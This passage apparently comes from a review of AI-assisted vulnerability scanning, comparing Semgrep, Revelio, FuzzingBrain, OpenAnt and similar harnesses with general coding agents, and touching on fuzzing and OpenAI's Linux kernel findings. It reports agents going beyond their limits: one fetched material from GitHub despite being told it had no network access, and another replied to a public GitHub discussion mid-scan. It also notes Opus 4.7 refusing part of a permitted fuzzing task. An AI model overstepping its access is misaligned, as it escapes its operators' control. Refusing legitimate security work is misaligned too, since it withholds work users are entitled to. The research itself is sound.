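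An agent given only a repository chooses which files to open. Semgrep's *Operationalizing AI-Powered Detection* (2026) describes a harness that instead selects the code for the model. Ordinary program analysis first lists the dangerous operations and the endpoints, the addresses where a web application accepts requests. For each item on the list, the harness extracts a slice of the program: the function itself, the functions on its call path, the route the data takes and any surrounding checks. The model receives these slices one at a time and judges whether an attacker could exploit them. The harness then removes duplicates and filters the results.

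On the site with the invoice page, the list would include `show_invoice` because it is an endpoint, so no rule would have to recognise the flaw. The model would get the function and any code that restricts access to it, and would only have to decide whether any of this code checks that the visitor owns the invoice.

The claimed benefit follows from splitting recall into two factors:

recall = share of the flaws that lie in code the model examines × share of those flaws that it recognises

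If an agent examines the code around a quarter of the flaws and recognises half of those it sees, its recall is 12.5%. Giving it a complete list of places to examine would raise recall to 50% without improving the model's judgement. Semgrep says that models working alone overlook up to 90% of endpoints.

A model that examines more code also has more opportunities to raise false alarms. Semgrep says this happened with its first version, and that it removed 90% of the extra noise by re-examining only the code that a change affects. This helps with repeated scans but not with a first scan, when all of the code is new.

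### Semgrep's benchmark of June 2026

In June 2026 Semgrep compared its harness with a guided prompt and with Anthropic's product Claude Security, all using Claude Opus 4.8. The guided prompt described the target flaws, common patterns, things to skip and a strategy for investigating. Semgrep also ran this prompt with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The test code came from open-source repositories in which Semgrep's researchers had already identified the real flaws.

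| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided prompt, Opus 4.8 | 71.4% | 12.6% | 21.4% | $0.77 |
| Guided prompt, GPT-5.5 | 68.8% | 9.2% | 16.3% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | 20.4% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | 53.5% | $0.62 |

At these rates, in code with 100 of the target flaws, Opus 4.8 would report about 13 real flaws and 5 false ones with the guided prompt, and about 44 real flaws and 19 false ones in Semgrep's harness. If the harness showed the model every relevant place in the code, the model recognised only 43.5% of the flaws it was shown. If the agent with only a prompt recognised flaws at the same rate, it must have examined the code around roughly 29% of them.

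Claude Security did no better than the prompt, so a harness is not an advantage in itself. It cost over 100 times as much per real flaw as Semgrep Multimodal, though the comparison may be unfair. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), which reports a later test, notes that Claude Security looks for many kinds of flaw. If it did so in June, its bill included searches for flaws that the test did not count. Anthropic also says that the product re-examines each result to prove or disprove it, which uses more of the model's time. Semgrep attributes its low cost to its harness using fewer tokens (units of text), which suggests that the $0.62 covers the use of the model but not a Semgrep subscription.

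Semgrep ran the test, chose the targets and sells the winning product. It does not state how many flaws the percentages are based on. The targets were probably IDORs, because Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published ten days later, reports an F1 of 53% on IDORs for the same combination of model and harness. IDORs suit a harness that goes through endpoints one by one, so the results may overstate how much the harness helps with other kinds of flaw.

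Semgrep's lead has also shrunk. In May it reported 8.2 times as many real flaws as plain Opus 4.6, and 19% of its reports were false, against 41% for the plain model. In June it reported 3.5 times as many, and precision was about the same with or without the harness. Semgrep says the gap narrowed because it had improved the rival prompt, which roughly doubled the recall of the models using it. Semgrep deserves credit for publishing that result, but it means that much of the earlier advantage came from comparing a finished product with a weak prompt. In a July test on IDORs, reported in Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026), the harness raised Opus 4.8's recall only from 21% to 32%, and precision fell from 91% to 73%.

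Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the benchmark. Its *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), published two weeks before the benchmark, partly agrees with Semgrep. It recommends dividing a codebase by endpoint, component or attack surface and giving each part to a separate agent. But it says that long, prescriptive checklists make a model find fewer new bugs, whereas Semgrep's detailed prompt did better than its simpler one. The two may not conflict, since Anthropic recommends describing a particular kind of flaw when the team wants to find that kind.

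### Whether agents skip code when left alone

Semgrep's explanation depends on agents leaving much of the code unexamined. *Antaeus* (2026), which presents a research system for finding logic flaws across a repository, provides separate evidence for this. The system gives the model every candidate function, along with relevant context from the rest of the code. With the same Claude and GPT models, it had higher recall than both ordinary agents and a simpler method that examined every function without this context. It found a confirmed flaw again in more than 85% of repeated runs, compared with under 60% for the agents.

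The agents examined only some of the functions even when the researchers gave them a ranked list. Giving an agent a list of endpoints may therefore not be enough, and the harness may have to take it through the list item by item. *Antaeus* also produced more false positives than the agents, as expected when a system examines everything.

*VulnGym* helps show which part of the search goes wrong. Its 184 security advisories cover 23 open-source repositories. Some describe flaws that an attacker can reach by several routes, so there are 408 routes in all. To get credit, an agent must locate both the entry point and the dangerous operation to within five lines. The test is easier than ordinary scanning in one respect, because the agent gets the advisory's title and description, which indicate what kind of flaw to look for.

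The researchers, several of whom work at Tencent, tried three models in three general harnesses on the 31 advisories with the longest paths through the code. The table gives the number of advisories for which each combination found at least one route.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

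DeepSeek's score ranged from 9.7% to 22.6% depending on the harness, but the best harness for DeepSeek was the worst for GLM. With GLM, OpenHands often returned no usable finding. These differences amount to two to four advisories, so the ranking of the harnesses could easily change in another run. None of the three harnesses is a specialised security product, and the test did not include a Claude or GPT model.

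The researchers also told the agents either the entry point or the dangerous operation and asked them to find the other. When the agents knew the dangerous operation, the best combination found 18.6% of the entry points. When they knew the entry point, the best found 30.2% of the dangerous operations. Seven of the nine combinations were worse at finding entry points than dangerous operations, one was better, and one did equally well at both. This fits Semgrep's argument, since program analysis can list entry points without the model.

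But program analysis can also filter out flaws before they reach the model. DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, uses quick pattern matching to choose which files its model will investigate. In the test by Tal and colleagues, this step selected a relevant file for only 56 of the 108 known flaws and dropped the other 52 before the model read any code. A harness designed for completeness can raise recall, but one that screens code to save money may limit recall to a low level.

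### Reviewing a single change

Knowing where to look is much easier when a model reviews a single change to a program. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* tests this kind of review on 265 real changes that each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine large projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and the JavaScript engine V8. The researchers, almost all at the University of Illinois, confirmed most of the flaws by running a reproducer on the code before the change, after it and after the later fix.

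Each agent got the change, its description and the rest of the repository, but no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained the actual cause. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the explanations, although it was also one of the models under test. Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts, and using Opus's verdicts instead of Sonnet's changed Opus's score by only one case.

| Model and harness | Recall | Mean cost per review | Mean time |
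|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 in Claude Code | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 min |
| GPT-6 Sol in Codex | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 min |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 min |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 min |
| Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 min |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Security | 47.5% | $3.74 | 7.3 min |
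| MiniMax M3 in Claude Code | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 min |

Codex Security, OpenAI's specialised harness, found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than the same model in the general Codex harness, at about five times the cost. Of the 31 flaws that only the general harness found, Codex Security returned an empty report for 21.

Codex Security was at some disadvantage. The researchers ran it on the text of each change, without multiple agents or long builds and tests, although OpenAI promotes the product partly for its ability to reproduce flaws by running code. A harness that reports less may also raise fewer false alarms. The researchers could not measure this because they had no complete list of the real flaws in each change, so an extra finding might have been correct.

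By contrast, Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness*, free sample security software that users can adapt, raised Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed. It found 31 flaws that plain Opus missed, but missed 11 that plain Opus found. The median cost per change rose from $0.35 to $3.65.

Much of the gain seems to come from reporting more possible flaws. The harness produced 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 for plain Opus. It found all ten timing-related flaws, while no general agent found more than six, and it found six flaws that every general agent missed. However, the reports that identified those six flaws each contained 14 to 32 findings. A developer who read only the first finding in each report would probably have caught no more flaws than with plain Opus.

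A team could also spend the extra money on more models. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together found 89.8% of the flaws in Claude Code and Codex, at a combined mean cost of about $8.79 per change. This approach costs more than the security harness but needs no security product. The researchers did not test whether running Opus 5.5 ten times would have found as many flaws as the harness did for the same money.

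In 68% of the general agents' misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. The change almost always included that file, so the agent seldom had to search for it. A harness that lists endpoints adds little in this setting, which may explain why the effects were much smaller than in Semgrep's test. The general agents found 69.6% of flaws whose cause lay in one file but 38.5% of those involving five or more, a variation in difficulty that a single recall figure does not show.

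### Newer models compared with better harnesses

Newer models bring large gains without any change to the harness. In the code review study, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol raised recall by 20.4 percentage points, more than twice the effect of either security harness. The newer model found 58 flaws that the older one had missed, and missed only four that the older one had found.

Semgrep's own results are similar. In June it wrote that "the harness turns out to matter more than the model version." In its August test on IDORs, Opus 4.8 with only a prompt had a recall of 14.3%, and Opus 5 had 38.2%. This 2.7-fold increase is not far below the 3.5-fold increase that Semgrep had credited to its harness. Earlier in the summer, Opus 4.8 inside Semgrep Multimodal had a recall of 43.5% in one test and 32% in another, so Opus 5 with only a prompt did about as well.

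Harnesses still made a large difference with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses in the August test, and the best result with any harness was 72.2%. Semgrep warns that it scored some setups with a language model and others with fixed rules, and that the scoring method affected the numbers enough to justify rerunning the test. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall with only a prompt rose from 19% in July to 34.5% in August, so some of the differences between harnesses could also come from changes in the test.

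A stronger model may need less of the information a harness supplies. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) studied this using DeepSec on a working program that passes requests to language models. The program's flaws were not public at the time of the scan, so the models could not have learned about them from published reports. The weakest version of the harness gave the model a minimal prompt. A stronger version added detailed instructions and a map of the program, built with CodeQL, showing how functions call each other and where data flows.

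The researchers scored each model by the severity of the flaws it found, from 5 points for a critical flaw down to 2 for a minor one. The richer harness raised the score of Gemma 4 31B, a small model, by 86%. Scores rose by 36% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Composer 2.5. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, improved by 2%, which is less than the normal variation between runs, though its share of false reports also fell.

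This result is consistent with Semgrep's. Both versions of the harness used DeepSec's first step to choose files and gave the model small batches to investigate, so even the minimal prompt came with help on where to look. The experiment tests whether extra explanation helps once the files have been chosen. It apparently helps a strong model very little, but it could be very useful to a team that wants to run a small model on its own machines.

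Galea Curmi and Wilde also compared 24 combinations of models and the software that runs them in DeepSec. The combinations found 265 confirmed flaws in total, but the most productive one found only 60.4% of these in two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were each found by only one model. This suggests that no single model was enough for this codebase, even in a specialised harness.

Some effects that vendors credit to a harness come from a few lines of instructions. Tal and colleagues tested Opus 5 on 20 flaws of the kinds that Claude Code's review command excludes or restricts. It caught 9 with the command and 16 with an ordinary audit prompt. The same study gives another reason not to judge a product by the model inside it. In Codex Security, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna matched 45 known flaws, while the larger GPT-5.6 Sol matched 34 and cost 35 times as much. Sol often pointed to the wrong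 line in the right file, so the scoring accounts for part of this gap.

The claim that the model is enough seems wrong for finding missing access checks across a whole repository, at least for mid-2026 models given a single prompt, because they examined too little of the code. The vendors' claim also fails, because Claude Security and Codex Security had no higher recall than a general setup with the same model. A harness helps when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a complete list of endpoints, and can hurt when it discards code or findings that the model would have handled well.

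### Harnesses a buyer could assemble

Even where a harness helps, a buyer may not need to get it from a vendor. The Defending Code harness costs nothing beyond the use of the model, and DeepSec is also free. According to a list kept by the blogger ndurner, Visa open-sourced its own scanning harness in July 2026. Visa had built the harness on lessons from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for partners with early access to its models.

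Anthropic's guide explains how to build one, using much the same steps as the commercial scanners. The team has to record which users, files and services it trusts, and set up a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system in which agents can safely run attacks. Anthropic says that having a separate agent try to disprove each finding roughly halved the share of findings that no attacker could exploit, and that requiring a working reproducer brought the false positive rate close to zero. These figures come from the experience of teams it worked with, and the guide doesn't give the underlying counts.

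*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes one complete system of this kind. Korda and Evron work at the security company Knostic, which has released the software under an open-source licence. OpenAnt splits a repository into functions and uses program analysis to keep only those that outside input can reach. A Claude model then sorts these by exposure, and another looks for flaws and simulates an attacker who has only a web browser. For each surviving finding, a model builds a small test environment and runs an attack in it.

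Korda and Evron ran OpenAnt on eight open-source projects, with this result:

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| All functions | 64,132 |
| Reachable from outside input | 2,281 |
| Classified as exposed | 586 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 |
| Still exploitable after the simulated attack | 190 |
| Reproduced in a running test | 144 |

The whole exercise cost $1,461.25, or about $10 for each reproduced flaw. Costs varied widely between projects, and the OpenSSL run cost $442.66 and reproduced one flaw. The reproduced flaws included 21 IDORs or missing authorization checks, which rule-based scanners seldom find. This is good evidence that a buyer can run a full scanning process at modest cost with free software and a general model.

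It is much weaker evidence that the harness improves detection. Korda and Evron did not run the same models without OpenAnt, and they give no recall figure. They estimate that analysing every function would have cost about $23,700, so the filter saves money, but nobody counted the real flaws it removed. It kept 89 of the 13,818 functions in Rails, a web framework. Much of Rails runs only when another application calls it, so the filter may have dropped code that an attacker can reach in practice. A model also wrote the tests that reproduced the flaws, and a badly designed test could confirm a flaw that doesn't exist.

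The buyer also has to operate the harness. Anthropic describes one team that told its agent it had no network access when it did, and the agent downloaded material from GitHub. In another case, an agent replied to a public GitHub discussion during a scan. A third team spent time on a vulnerability that was present only because the agent had installed an older version of a library than the one in use. A vendor can take over much of the work of preventing such mistakes.

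The surrounding software cannot supply the buyer's knowledge of its own systems. One team in Anthropic's guide had a false positive rate of 40% even though its findings were reproducible. Developers rejected the false positives because the attacks depended on people or inputs that the project had chosen to trust. Semgrep asks its customers for the same kind of information, through written instructions and uploaded design documents. False alarms about one test customer's back-office account stopped after the customer explained that the account was allowed to see sensitive records. The buyer has to provide this information with either kind of harness.

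The list of endpoints seems to be the most important part of Semgrep Multimodal, and it may be fairly easy to copy for a single application. The web frameworks Flask and Rails, for example, each have a command that prints an application's endpoints. A buyer could write a script that gives a model each endpoint in turn, along with the relevant access-control code. Semgrep's analysis should have an advantage in a company with many languages and frameworks, or with checks spread over many files. None of these experiments compared Semgrep Multimodal with such a script on the same code and with the same model, so its 3.5-fold lead over a prompt doesn't show how far it is ahead of what a competent team could build.

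## Experiments on memory bugs: coding agents, fuzzers and proof by execution

In most of the experiments so far, a person or another model had to decide whether a finding was real, and the scoring rule sometimes changed which tool ranked first. Memory errors in C and C++ allow a cleaner test because running the program can confirm them. Programs in these languages manage their own memory, so a mistake in a length calculation can make a program read or write past the end of its reserved space. Developers can compile such a program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to the program and reports an error if one fails while it runs. If a scanner's input triggers a sanitizer error, the error is real, however well or badly the scanner explains it.

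AddressSanitizer detects reads and writes outside the memory a program has reserved, and uses of memory the program has already released. Other sanitizers detect reads of memory the program never filled, and arithmetic that overflows. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a place in a program as vulnerable if and only if some input makes a sanitizer report a crash there on every run.

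This definition works better for measuring precision than for judging a bug's importance. A program that stops because it followed a null pointer has a real bug, but an attacker can seldom use it to do more than crash the program. The definition also doesn't help measure recall, because failing to find a crashing input doesn't prove that none exists.

### How a fuzzer works

Fuzzers were confirming memory errors by execution long before language models could. Suppose a developer wants to fuzz a library that reads PNG images. She first writes a fuzz driver, a short program that takes a block of bytes and hands it to the library as an image. (Fuzzing researchers often call this a harness, but it is unrelated to the harness around a language model.) She compiles both with a sanitizer and with extra code that records which branches of the program run. The fuzzer then repeats a simple cycle:

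1. It picks a file from its collection, which at first holds a few valid images.
2. It changes the file at random, for example by flipping some bits or deleting a block.
3. It runs the driver on the changed file.
4. If the program ran code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds the file to its collection. Otherwise it discards the file.
5. If the sanitizer reports an error, the fuzzer saves the file as a reproducer.

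The fourth step makes the fuzzer "coverage-guided", which can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. Suppose the library rejects any file that lacks a certain four-byte marker. If the code compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the partly correct file and builds on it. It then needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts, assuming it guesses at random in the right place. If the code compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct marker reaches no new branch, and the fuzzer needs about 256⁴ attempts, or 4.3 billion.

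A valid starting image avoids this problem because it already contains the marker. Checksums are harder to handle because almost any change to the file makes the stored checksum wrong. Sheng and colleagues also mention protocols that require several correct messages in a row before the interesting code runs.

Once the driver exists, fuzzing needs little except computer time, and the fuzzer can run again on every new version. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for open-source software, does this continuously for more than 1,000 projects. But a fuzzer never reaches code that its driver doesn't call, and it misses flaws that don't violate memory rules. For instance, it could repeatedly request the invoice page from the earlier IDOR example without detecting that one customer was reading another's invoices.

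Fuzzers also miss many memory errors. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 13 fuzzers on Magma, a collection of programs with known flaws. The best fuzzer, AFL++, detected only a third of the flaws.

### Revelio and three coding agents

Hou and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built Revelio to find the errors that fuzzers miss. It looks for possible flaws first and proves them in a separate step. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each source file several times with a different question each time and lists possible memory errors. Simple static analysis helps by flagging function inputs that the code doesn't seem to check. The prompts favour quantity because false suspicions do little harm at this stage.

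The harness then removes duplicates, works out which of the project's existing drivers can reach each suspicious function, and ranks the rest. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tries to write an input that triggers each of the highest-ranked suspected flaws. The harness runs the input under a sanitizer and returns the output so the model can correct its attempt. The harness reports a flaw only if the final input triggers the sanitizer again in a fresh run, which guards against false reports from a model that misreads a log.

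The researchers compared Revelio with three general coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Sorcar. They used 100 projects from the CyberGym benchmark, each with one known memory flaw. The prompts for the coding agents described the same two stages, but no software enforced them. In the table, the total cost is the number of confirmed flaws multiplied by the cost per confirmed flaw.

| System and models | Confirmed flaws | Recall of the 100 known flaws | False reports | Cost per confirmed flaw | Total cost |
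|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 175 | 69% | 0% | $9.10 | $1,593 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 55 | 53% | 49% | $16.20 | $891 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 39 | 39% | 60% | $8.96 | $349 |
| Sorcar, Opus 4.7 | 31 | 31% | 28% | $6.27 | $194 |

Some of Claude Code's results come from the older Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.7 refused part of the work or Claude Code's usage policy blocked it. Refusals are a practical drawback for a team that wants to replace a fuzzer with a coding agent, since a fuzzer has no refusal mechanism.

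The gap between 175 flaws and 55 exaggerates Revelio's advantage. Claude Code and Codex each reported about one flaw per project, while Revelio tried to prove up to five suspected flaws per project. Nearly all the flaws the coding agents confirmed were already known, and they might have found more if told to keep looking after the first.

Recall of the known flaws is a fairer measure, and Revelio found 69% of them, compared with 53% for Claude Code. Revelio also spent far more in total. It cost about $23 for each known flaw it found, compared with about $17 for Claude Code and $9 for Codex. The claim that Revelio costs about the same per flaw as the agents holds only if the 106 additional flaws are counted too.

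Revelio makes no false reports because it reports only flaws that cause a crash. Anyone could filter Claude Code's 107 reports the same way by rerunning each reproducer under a sanitizer. That would leave the 55 confirmed flaws and no false reports, so this benefit doesn't require buying a product. The other 49% of the reports include any real flaws for which Claude Code wrote a reproducer that didn't work.

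A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the harness, because it used Sonnet 4.6 throughout and total spending was similar. With a bare prompt, the model found 6 flaws for about $100. Two more detailed prompts found 7 and 11, and the full harness found 14 for about $118. Recall of known flaws was 60% with all three prompts and 80% with the harness. But the sample was tiny. Six findings at 60% recall mean at most ten known flaws, so the harness found at most two more of them than the prompts did. In Semgrep's June 2026 benchmark, a harness also raised the recall of an unchanged model.

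To save money, Hou and colleagues told every system in the 100-project test which file contained the known flaw. They argue that this doesn't affect recall, since Revelio examines every file anyway. But in a full scan, the stronger model would try to prove a suspicion about that file only if it ranked above suspicions about the other files. The hint probably helped the coding agents even more, since agents searching a whole repository tend to skip much of it.

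### New flaws in heavily fuzzed projects

Hou and colleagues also ran Revelio without hints on seven randomly chosen projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years. The projects included the PDF library Poppler and the network server DNSMasq, and the largest had 911,000 lines of code. Revelio found 19 previously unknown memory errors for about $300, or $16 each. It took a median of 65 minutes per project. Maintainers confirmed and fixed ten of the errors within about two weeks.

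Reading the code and listing suspected bugs took 28% of the money, and trying to prove that they were real took the other 72%. Proof by execution therefore makes a model scan much more expensive, but it saves people from reading reports about bugs that don't exist.

It still requires some human work. The researchers checked every finding by hand before contacting maintainers, and they set aside 16 null-pointer crashes as ordinary bugs. The standard severity formula rated all 19 remaining findings moderate or higher, but the researchers judged that about half were probably low severity, such as flaws that can only crash a program.

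One of the flaws, CVE-2026-42216, is a simple mistake that survived years of fuzzing. It had been in OpenEXR, a library for image files, for ten years. OpenEXR stores a list of names in compressed form, where each entry begins with the number of characters it shares with the previous name. When the previous name is longer than 255 characters, the code reads two bytes for this number without checking that the entry has two bytes. To trigger the error, a fuzzer must produce a file that passes all the earlier format checks and has a very long name followed by a nearly empty entry.

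A static analyser can easily spot the unchecked read, but a large C program has many safe reads that look like it, so a person would have to work through a long list of warnings. Revelio's model could work out from the code what the file had to contain, build that file, and use the sanitizer to confirm the error.

### Models that steer fuzzers

A model can also work with a fuzzer. FuzzingBrain V2, which Sheng and colleagues built at Texas A&M University, starts from a project's existing OSS-Fuzz drivers. Static analysis lists the functions that each driver can reach. One agent reads the driver and divides the reachable code by feature, such as "PNG chunk parsing". Other agents examine one function at a time, because models given several at once tend to concentrate on some and overlook the rest.

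When an agent suspects a flaw, it describes the location by the program's logic, such as the copy operation at the end of a certain branch. The researchers avoid line numbers because models often get them wrong. A second agent traces the calls that lead to that code and looks for checks that would make it safe. A third tries to write a crashing input, with help from the fuzzer. Another agent writes new starting files for the fuzzer, some based on suspicions that proved false. A file that failed to trigger a crash may still lead the fuzzer into code it would not have reached through random changes.

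Sheng and colleagues tested FuzzingBrain V2 on 40 flaws in C and C++ programs from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, and it found 36. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held this final in 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. FuzzingBrain V2 uses some models released after the final, so this result comes from a later test and is not a contest score.

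In their introduction, Sheng and colleagues also report 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 open-source projects. In their abstract, they report 29 flaws in 12 projects and say that maintainers confirmed and fixed all 29. The higher figure may include reports that maintainers had not yet answered, so 29 is the safer number.

The contest produced several systems that combine models with older tools. According to Hou and colleagues, three of the entries, Atlantis, Buttercup and Artiphishell, found flaws through AI-assisted fuzzing, produced a reproducer for each and wrote a patch. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboDuck, an entry built by the security company Theori, used a model to judge whether each static-analysis alert was likely to be real and passed only the top fifth to an expensive agent.

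The contest showed that such combinations can find real flaws in production software without a person directing them. Because the entries competed as whole systems, the results cannot show how many of the flaws a fuzzer or a model would have found without the other.

### A small model that ranks functions

De Wachter and colleagues, of the companies Cyrex and Deus Rex, asked how large a model needs to be to search for memory errors. They used Intern-Decision-4B, a free model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small enough to run on a gaming PC. The model reads a function and a fixed question, such as whether the code handles data from an untrusted source, and gives each permitted answer a score instead of writing text.

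Ordinary programs search for functions that may contain bugs. One kind goes through a project's history for security fixes that added a check in one place, then looks for similar places that still lack it. Another looks for risky patterns, such as copying an input-dependent number of bytes into a fixed-size buffer. The small model scores the functions these programs find. Stronger coding agents and human reviewers then start with the highest-scoring functions and try to produce a crash.

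The small model is a poor detector by itself. Given a random vulnerable function and a random safe one from other code, it scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the safe function was the repaired version of the same code, the figure fell to 56%. In one case, the repair changed only one index in the JSON library cJSON, and the score fell only from 0.307 to 0.294.

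The researchers measured the recall of the search on 75 publicly registered flaws:

| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| All known flaws in the test | 75 |
| Search programs selected the affected function | 29 |
| Function remained after limits on the number per project | 18 |
| Model placed it among the project's first 25 | 16 |

A random order would have placed about 11 of these flaws in the first 25, so the model's ranking helped a little. Most of the missed flaws were lost before the ranking, because the search programs recognise only certain patterns. They selected 18 of the 41 flaws in which a program writes outside the reserved space, but only 2 of the 8 in which it uses released memory. As with DeepSec's file selection, the model could not assess what the first step discarded.

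Even so, the campaign searched more than 4,000 projects and confirmed 187 memory errors. Each caused a crash under AddressSanitizer and again in a second build with extra protections. This is a lower standard of proof than Revelio's, which requires an input that enters through one of the project's existing drivers. De Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a crash in their reproducers doesn't by itself show that outside input can reach the flaw in the program people use. They rated 160 of the 187 as high or critical, but these ratings assume the worst possible outcome.

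De Wachter and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness matters more than the size of the model, though they describe this as an interpretation, not the result of a controlled comparison. Their ranking results offer some support, since a model with 27 billion parameters separated vulnerable from safe functions almost exactly as well as the small one (74% against 73%). But stronger models did the checking that turned suspicions into findings, and the researchers recorded neither those models' cost nor the reviewers' time. The experiment therefore supports using a small model to decide which functions to read first, but it cannot show that a good harness makes a strong model unnecessary.

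The choice of projects is another reason for doubt. The final rounds concentrated on software outside OSS-Fuzz, where 20% of leads survived a first check, compared with 4–12% for more widely used software. Mature, heavily fuzzed code produced no findings, whereas Revelio, which used stronger models, found errors in seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. The two groups chose different projects, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the strength of the model may matter most where fuzzers have already found the easier bugs.

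### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

The largest result of this kind comes from OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026. In one run, the company's automated system confirmed 948 local privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and drafted patches for them. Such flaws let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine gain administrator rights. News reports that month used the paper's figures to credit OpenAI with finding nearly 1,000 ways to take over a Linux machine, at a cost of about $1.2 million.

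*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the system's stages. Scout agents choose parts of the kernel to examine, and analyst agents look there for suspicious logic. Other agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can crash safely. The system reproduced 1,724 flaws, and a further stage showed that 948 of them could give an attacker administrator rights. As with a sanitizer, running the code shows whether the claim is true.

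Leong's article opens by saying that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws. This overstates the result, because the system drafted patches that, as Leong later writes, were candidates for human review. According to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), people at OpenAI reviewed the findings before sending them and the proposed fixes to the kernel's maintainers.

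De Wachter and colleagues give the exact cost stated by OpenAI, $1,213,430 in API credits, which pay for use of the model. This allows a simple calculation:

$1,213,430 ÷ 948 = $1,280 per privilege-escalation flaw

$1,213,430 ÷ 1,724 = $704 per reproduced flaw

OpenAI describes its figure as an upper bound, but the figure covers only the use of the model and excludes the work of the people who reviewed the findings.

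Each kernel flaw cost $1,280, about 80 times as much as each of Revelio's 19, but that price covered more work. Revelio stops as soon as a sanitizer reports an error, while OpenAI's system then tested what an attacker could gain from each flaw and drafted a repair. OpenAI's system also used an expensive frontier model, while Revelio used cheap and mid-priced ones. Neither price is a good estimate of what a company would pay to scan its own code.

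The run is also limited evidence about general models. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, so a customer with an ordinary GPT model may get different results. Fuzzers such as Syzkaller also test the kernel, and more fuzzing might have found some of the 1,724 flaws, but the totals don't show how many.

The cost of this work is falling quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tests seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Eight months before the report, the best model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. Xint describes the flaw as out of reach in May 2026, but a model found it for $43 in July, and another run in September cost about $4. Xint sells AI security testing, and a result on one flaw is weak evidence about others, but a tenfold fall in two months suggests that the dollar figures from Revelio and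 OpenAI will soon be out of date.

### Whether a model can replace a fuzzer

Models find memory errors that fuzzers miss. The best evidence is the 19 new flaws that Revelio found, because its inputs had to enter through the projects' existing drivers. A fuzzer using the same drivers could in principle have reached the same code, but years of fuzzing had not exposed these errors.

Fuzzers also find errors that models miss. The 100 flaws in this test come from CyberGym, which took them from a collection of bugs that OSS-Fuzz discovered, so a fuzzer had already found all of them. Revelio missed 31, even though it was given the file to examine, and Claude Code missed 47. The comparison is uneven because OSS-Fuzz had years of computer time, while Revelio cost about $16 per project. Even so, a team that replaced its fuzzer with one of these systems would probably miss some real bugs. The result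 also weakens Hou and colleagues' suggestion that AI agents are close to solving the detection of memory flaws. They compare agents with fuzzers using results from different test collections, which they acknowledge are not directly comparable.

Replacing the fuzzer would also save less work than it seems. Revelio and FuzzingBrain V2 both need a program that compiles, a sanitizer and working drivers, which is most of what a team has to maintain for fuzzing. Once these exist, running the fuzzer as well takes mainly computer time. For a team that has never fuzzed its code, writing the drivers is a large part of the work. Sheng and colleagues mention OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which uses language models to write drivers automatically, so wider use of models could lead to more fuzzing.

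## Experiments on repeated scans and on different models

Buyers use scanners to confirm repairs as well as to find flaws, so they need repeatable results. Suppose a scanner reports a certain flaw in 60% of its runs. If a developer writes a patch that doesn't work and scans again, there is a 40% chance that the new report will omit the flaw and the patch will seem to have worked. About 6% of the time, three scans in a row would all miss the flaw. For the same reason, an empty report gives an auditor little evidence that a program is free of a given kind of flaw.

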